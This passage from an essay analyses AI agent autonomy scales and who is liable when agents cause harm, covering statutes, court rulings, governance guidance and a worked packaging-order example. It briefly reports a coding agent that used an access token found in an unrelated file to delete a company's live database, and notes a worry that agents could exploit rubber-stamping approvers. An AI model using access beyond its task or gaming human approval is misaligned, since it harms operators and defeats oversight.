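| 3 | Consultant | Pause the agent and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve or refuse consequential actions, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
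| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

A user who moves from level 4 to level 5 loses the power to refuse individual actions. An observer who objects to one purchase must either let it go through or shut down the whole agent.

As long as users read what they approve, a distracted user should only slow a level 4 agent down, because the agent waits for approval. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users stop reading what they approve, and about agents that could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They note that if a level 4 agent can do something dangerous after a single click, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

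Users may also misunderstand their role. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), some participants were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Feng and colleagues also count an AI agent as a user when it sends requests to another agent. An agent that approves another agent's purchases fills the approver's role but cannot pay damages, so a rule that assigned liability by role would still have to identify a person or company behind that agent.

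### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability, which is how well it performs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a simple program that runs calculations all day unattended has high autonomy. They illustrate this by describing one research assistant at all five autonomy levels, with the same model, tools and user request.

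An agent's autonomy is a design choice, not an automatic result of its capability. This matters for responsibility because someone decided how little control to leave the user. Feng and colleagues mostly discuss the developer's choices, but a company that uses the agent can often change the settings too. An investigator therefore needs to know both the agent's autonomy level and who switched the approvals off.

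"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. The certificate would be useful evidence against a company that ran an agent above its certified level.

The proposed test for awarding certificates is less convincing. The tester runs the agent without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. A capable agent might pass alone and get the top level even if its developer built it to ask permission.

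### What the agent can reach and undo

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy and add a second scale for "agency", which covers what an agent can see and change:

1. It works only with the text it receives.
2. It uses safe internal tools, such as a program that checks forms.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
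5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A mistaken payment is just as hard to recover if someone carefully approved it as if no one did. They also argue that the two scales constrain each other, because people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent. An agent that monitors new legislation and writes briefings can reasonably run unattended, while one that files contracts probably should not. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch, not based on measurements.

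An AI agent may be able to reach more than anyone intended, so grading it by its assigned task can greatly understate its reach. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, used for testing changes, ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

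The second scale helps identify who could have prevented a loss. Whoever left the token in a readable file had indirect control over what the agent could delete, even if they never used the agent.

The same level number can still mean different things on different scales. At level 5, Safin and Balta allow the human to intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues give the human observer only an off-switch. A contract that refers to "level 5" should specify which scale it uses.

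### Levels defined by accountability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil scheme that grades what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The allowed level reflects "the level of accountability that an organization is willing to assume".

At A1 a person calls on the agent for each task, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded against harm. At A4 people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

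ExxonMobil uses the scheme to restrict agents to less than they are capable of doing. One agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data is capable of level 4 work, but the company limits it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is capable of level 3 work, but the company allows it only to advise because a wrong decision about underground equipment is largely irreversible.

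This is a sensible rule for granting permission. A company that would not accept responsibility for an unsupervised purchase should not allow one. The company is deciding in advance about its own conduct.

The descriptions of the levels also include a judgement about responsibility. Zheng and colleagues write that failures at A4 come from design errors rather than mistakes in execution, and that failures at A5 reflect gaps in accountability and governance. But an agent's level cannot establish the cause of a failure in advance. For example, an A4 agent might buy the wrong part because a supplier listed it under the wrong number.

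They also say that the advice-only setting keeps accountability "squarely with the human decision-maker". Yet they chose that setting partly because nobody can check the agent's output against an independent record of the truth. The engineers may catch many errors using their own expertise and some verification tools, but A2 does not indicate whether they could have caught a particular error.

A company also cannot set its liability to outsiders by choosing how much accountability to accept. If a worker is injured, a file showing that managers had reviewed the risk and approved A4 could help the worker prove that the managers knew about it.

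### Moving liability along the scale

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the think tank Interface, explicitly ties liability to autonomy. On its five-level scale, liability stays mostly with the user at the lower levels and moves towards the developer at the higher ones. The brief is not quite consistent about where the change begins. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but its main text groups level 3 with the levels at which the user is in charge.

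Interface takes Britain's automated vehicle laws as its model and describes developers as directly liable for offences that result from how a car drives. This overstates the British Act, under which the company does not become guilty of the driving offence. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no equivalent of Britain's authorisation for self-driving cars, which leaves users with more to check themselves.

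Interface also points out the main danger in its own proposal. If less control always meant less liability, a user could escape responsibility by choosing the most autonomous agent available and leaving it alone. Interface therefore proposes that users keep some duty to choose and deploy agents carefully. This seems right, and it means that an agent's autonomy level alone cannot determine who is liable.

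### The defence that California removed

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both an agent's developer and a company that only uses the agent.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains that claimants still have to prove every element of their case, so the statute alone does not make anyone liable. Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

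The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. It cited one attempt, a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars.

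The statute therefore blocks a defence that was unlikely to succeed anyway. Its main value is probably in saving claimants the cost of contesting that defence. It also rules out one form of conflation, the inference that no person is liable because a machine was in control, but it does not rule out the closely related argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

### What a developer could have foreseen

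In an American negligence case, a court may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty, whether the defendant took reasonable care, and whether the harm was too remote from the careless act. The result often depends on how broadly the court describes the harm.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of a home-control agent that starts a fire by turning on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. The resident will argue that an agent with control of a stove could obviously cause a fire, while the developer will argue that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of decisions that caused this fire.

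Abungu wants courts to use the broader description when they decide whether a duty exists. He argues that developers choose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, and should not benefit in court from that unpredictability. He would keep the detailed questions about reasonable care and remoteness, so a developer could still win if it had been careful or the accident was bizarre.

The argument is strongest where developers had a real alternative, such as requiring confirmation before the agent could turn on a stove. It is weaker for the model's inner workings, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model fully understandable, though a developer can still choose not to connect such a model to a stove.

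This proposal would change the law in some states and covers only personal injury. Abungu reports that other scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, also favour asking about the general kind of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear what courts will do.

Juries may judge developers more harshly than legal doctrine requires. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Jurors would be wrong to do so without considering the evidence about the safeguards themselves. If the safeguards were good, a company that took reasonable care would owe the victim nothing under negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when reasonable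 care cannot remove the risk.

### A German ruling and Singapore's guidance

The clearest recent ruling on AI output concerns statements rather than purchases. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements".

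The decision contrasts with the 2013 French ruling on Google's search suggestions, but it comes from a lower court, so other German judges need not follow it.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) and the data scientist Nathan Sanders draw a wider lesson from the Munich ruling. According to Heaton, they argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, as an employee does when buying goods for a firm. The analogy works well for a company that lets software deal with its customers. But Google both built and deployed its system, so the case gives little guidance when one company builds an agent and another uses it.

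Brinsa reports a similar position from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position indicates how the agency may approach a case, but it does not bind a court. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still called the question of who answers for harm to consumers "wide open".

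Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. IMDA wants people to remain accountable and asks organisations to:

- limit an agent's tools and access before using it
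- require human approval at significant points, such as irreversible actions
- monitor how often and how quickly people override the agent, to detect automation bias
- tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for.

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It therefore recommends choosing checkpoints carefully and auditing whether the oversight still works. It also advises organisations to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes this as clarifying how organisations share risk with parties such as model developers.

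The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not by itself make a company liable. Interface notes that courts consider policymakers' guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires, so a court might still use the framework as evidence.

### An agent orders too many boxes

Suppose a Californian food company uses an outside developer's agent to buy packaging. A clerk asks it to order 500 printed boxes at $10 each. It orders 5,000, so the bill is $50,000 instead of $5,000. The packaging supplier prints the boxes with the company's logo and cannot resell them.

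In one version of the case, the clerk approved the order, which was one of 200 requests that day. In the other, the agent placed the order without asking for approval, and the clerk could only read its log and switch it off.

| Scheme | Clerk approved | Clerk only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 |
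| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A4 or A5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Highest risk tier | Highest risk tier |

Liu and colleagues give the same result both times because they put any agent with full authority to carry out transactions in their top tier. None of the grades shows whether the clerk could have caught the extra zero.

The food company probably owes the supplier $50,000 in both versions. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The company may be able to cancel if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the order was a mistake, for example because the company had never bought more than 500 boxes. The clerk owes the supplier nothing because she was buying openly for her employer.

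The clerk who approved the request had a duty to check requests with reasonable care. With 200 requests in an eight-hour day, she had 2.4 minutes for each if she did nothing else, or 36 seconds if she had two hours for approvals. She had a fair chance to notice if the screen clearly showed "5,000 boxes, $50,000". If it showed only the supplier's name and an "approve" button, she had formal control but very little ability to use it.

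Even if she was careless, her employer is more likely to discipline her than to recover the money from her, which is unlikely. Employers seldom sue staff over ordinary mistakes, and California makes it particularly hard to charge employees for them. How carefully someone must read the 200th request of the day is still open to argument.

**The clerk who observed** could use the off-switch to prevent another order but not to undo this one, so it is hard to blame her for the purchase itself. But if the supplier accepted cancellations until the evening and her job included reading the log every afternoon, she had a duty and a realistic way to limit the loss, and missing the entry could be a breach.

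**The food company** chose the agent, gave it access to payments and decided how the clerk would supervise it. It could have capped orders at $10,000 or had the agent save larger ones as drafts. If only orders above $10,000 had needed approval, the clerk might have seen four requests that day instead of 200. Failing to set a limit may be poor management, but the supplier does not need to prove that to get paid.

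The developer's duties to the food company depend first on their contract, which may guarantee a level of performance or cap damages. A negligence claim would be difficult, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss, especially where a contract already covers the matter. Abungu's proposal would not help the company, since nobody was injured. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive would not cover this loss either.

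If the clerk approved the order, the developer will say that its customer, the food company, made the final decision. The company can reply that the developer designed an approval screen that people would predictably stop reading. If the clerk only observed, the developer's defence will depend on who turned approvals off. It is strong if the company did so despite a clear warning, and weak if the agent came with approvals off and nobody told the company.

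| Question | Clerk approved | Clerk only observed | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the food company owe the supplier? | Probably | Probably | Mostly settled, with an exception for obvious mistakes |
| Does the clerk owe the supplier? | No | No | Settled |
| Must the clerk repay her employer? | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Mostly settled, but the care an approver owes is open |
| Must the developer repay the food company? | Perhaps, though the approval hurts the claim | Perhaps, depending on who removed the approvals | The contract comes first, and the rest is argument |
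| Can a defendant in a Californian harm claim blame the AI's autonomy? | No | No | Settled by statute |

The clerk's approval makes no difference to the supplier, but it could shift the loss from the developer to the food company. That would be hard to justify if she never had time to read the order, because her click would have moved the liability without giving anyone more control.

A consumer who used a shopping agent would be worse off than the clerk, because she would be the buyer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software. It does not clearly cover a mistake by the consumer's own agent, so she might have to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the company that provided the agent.
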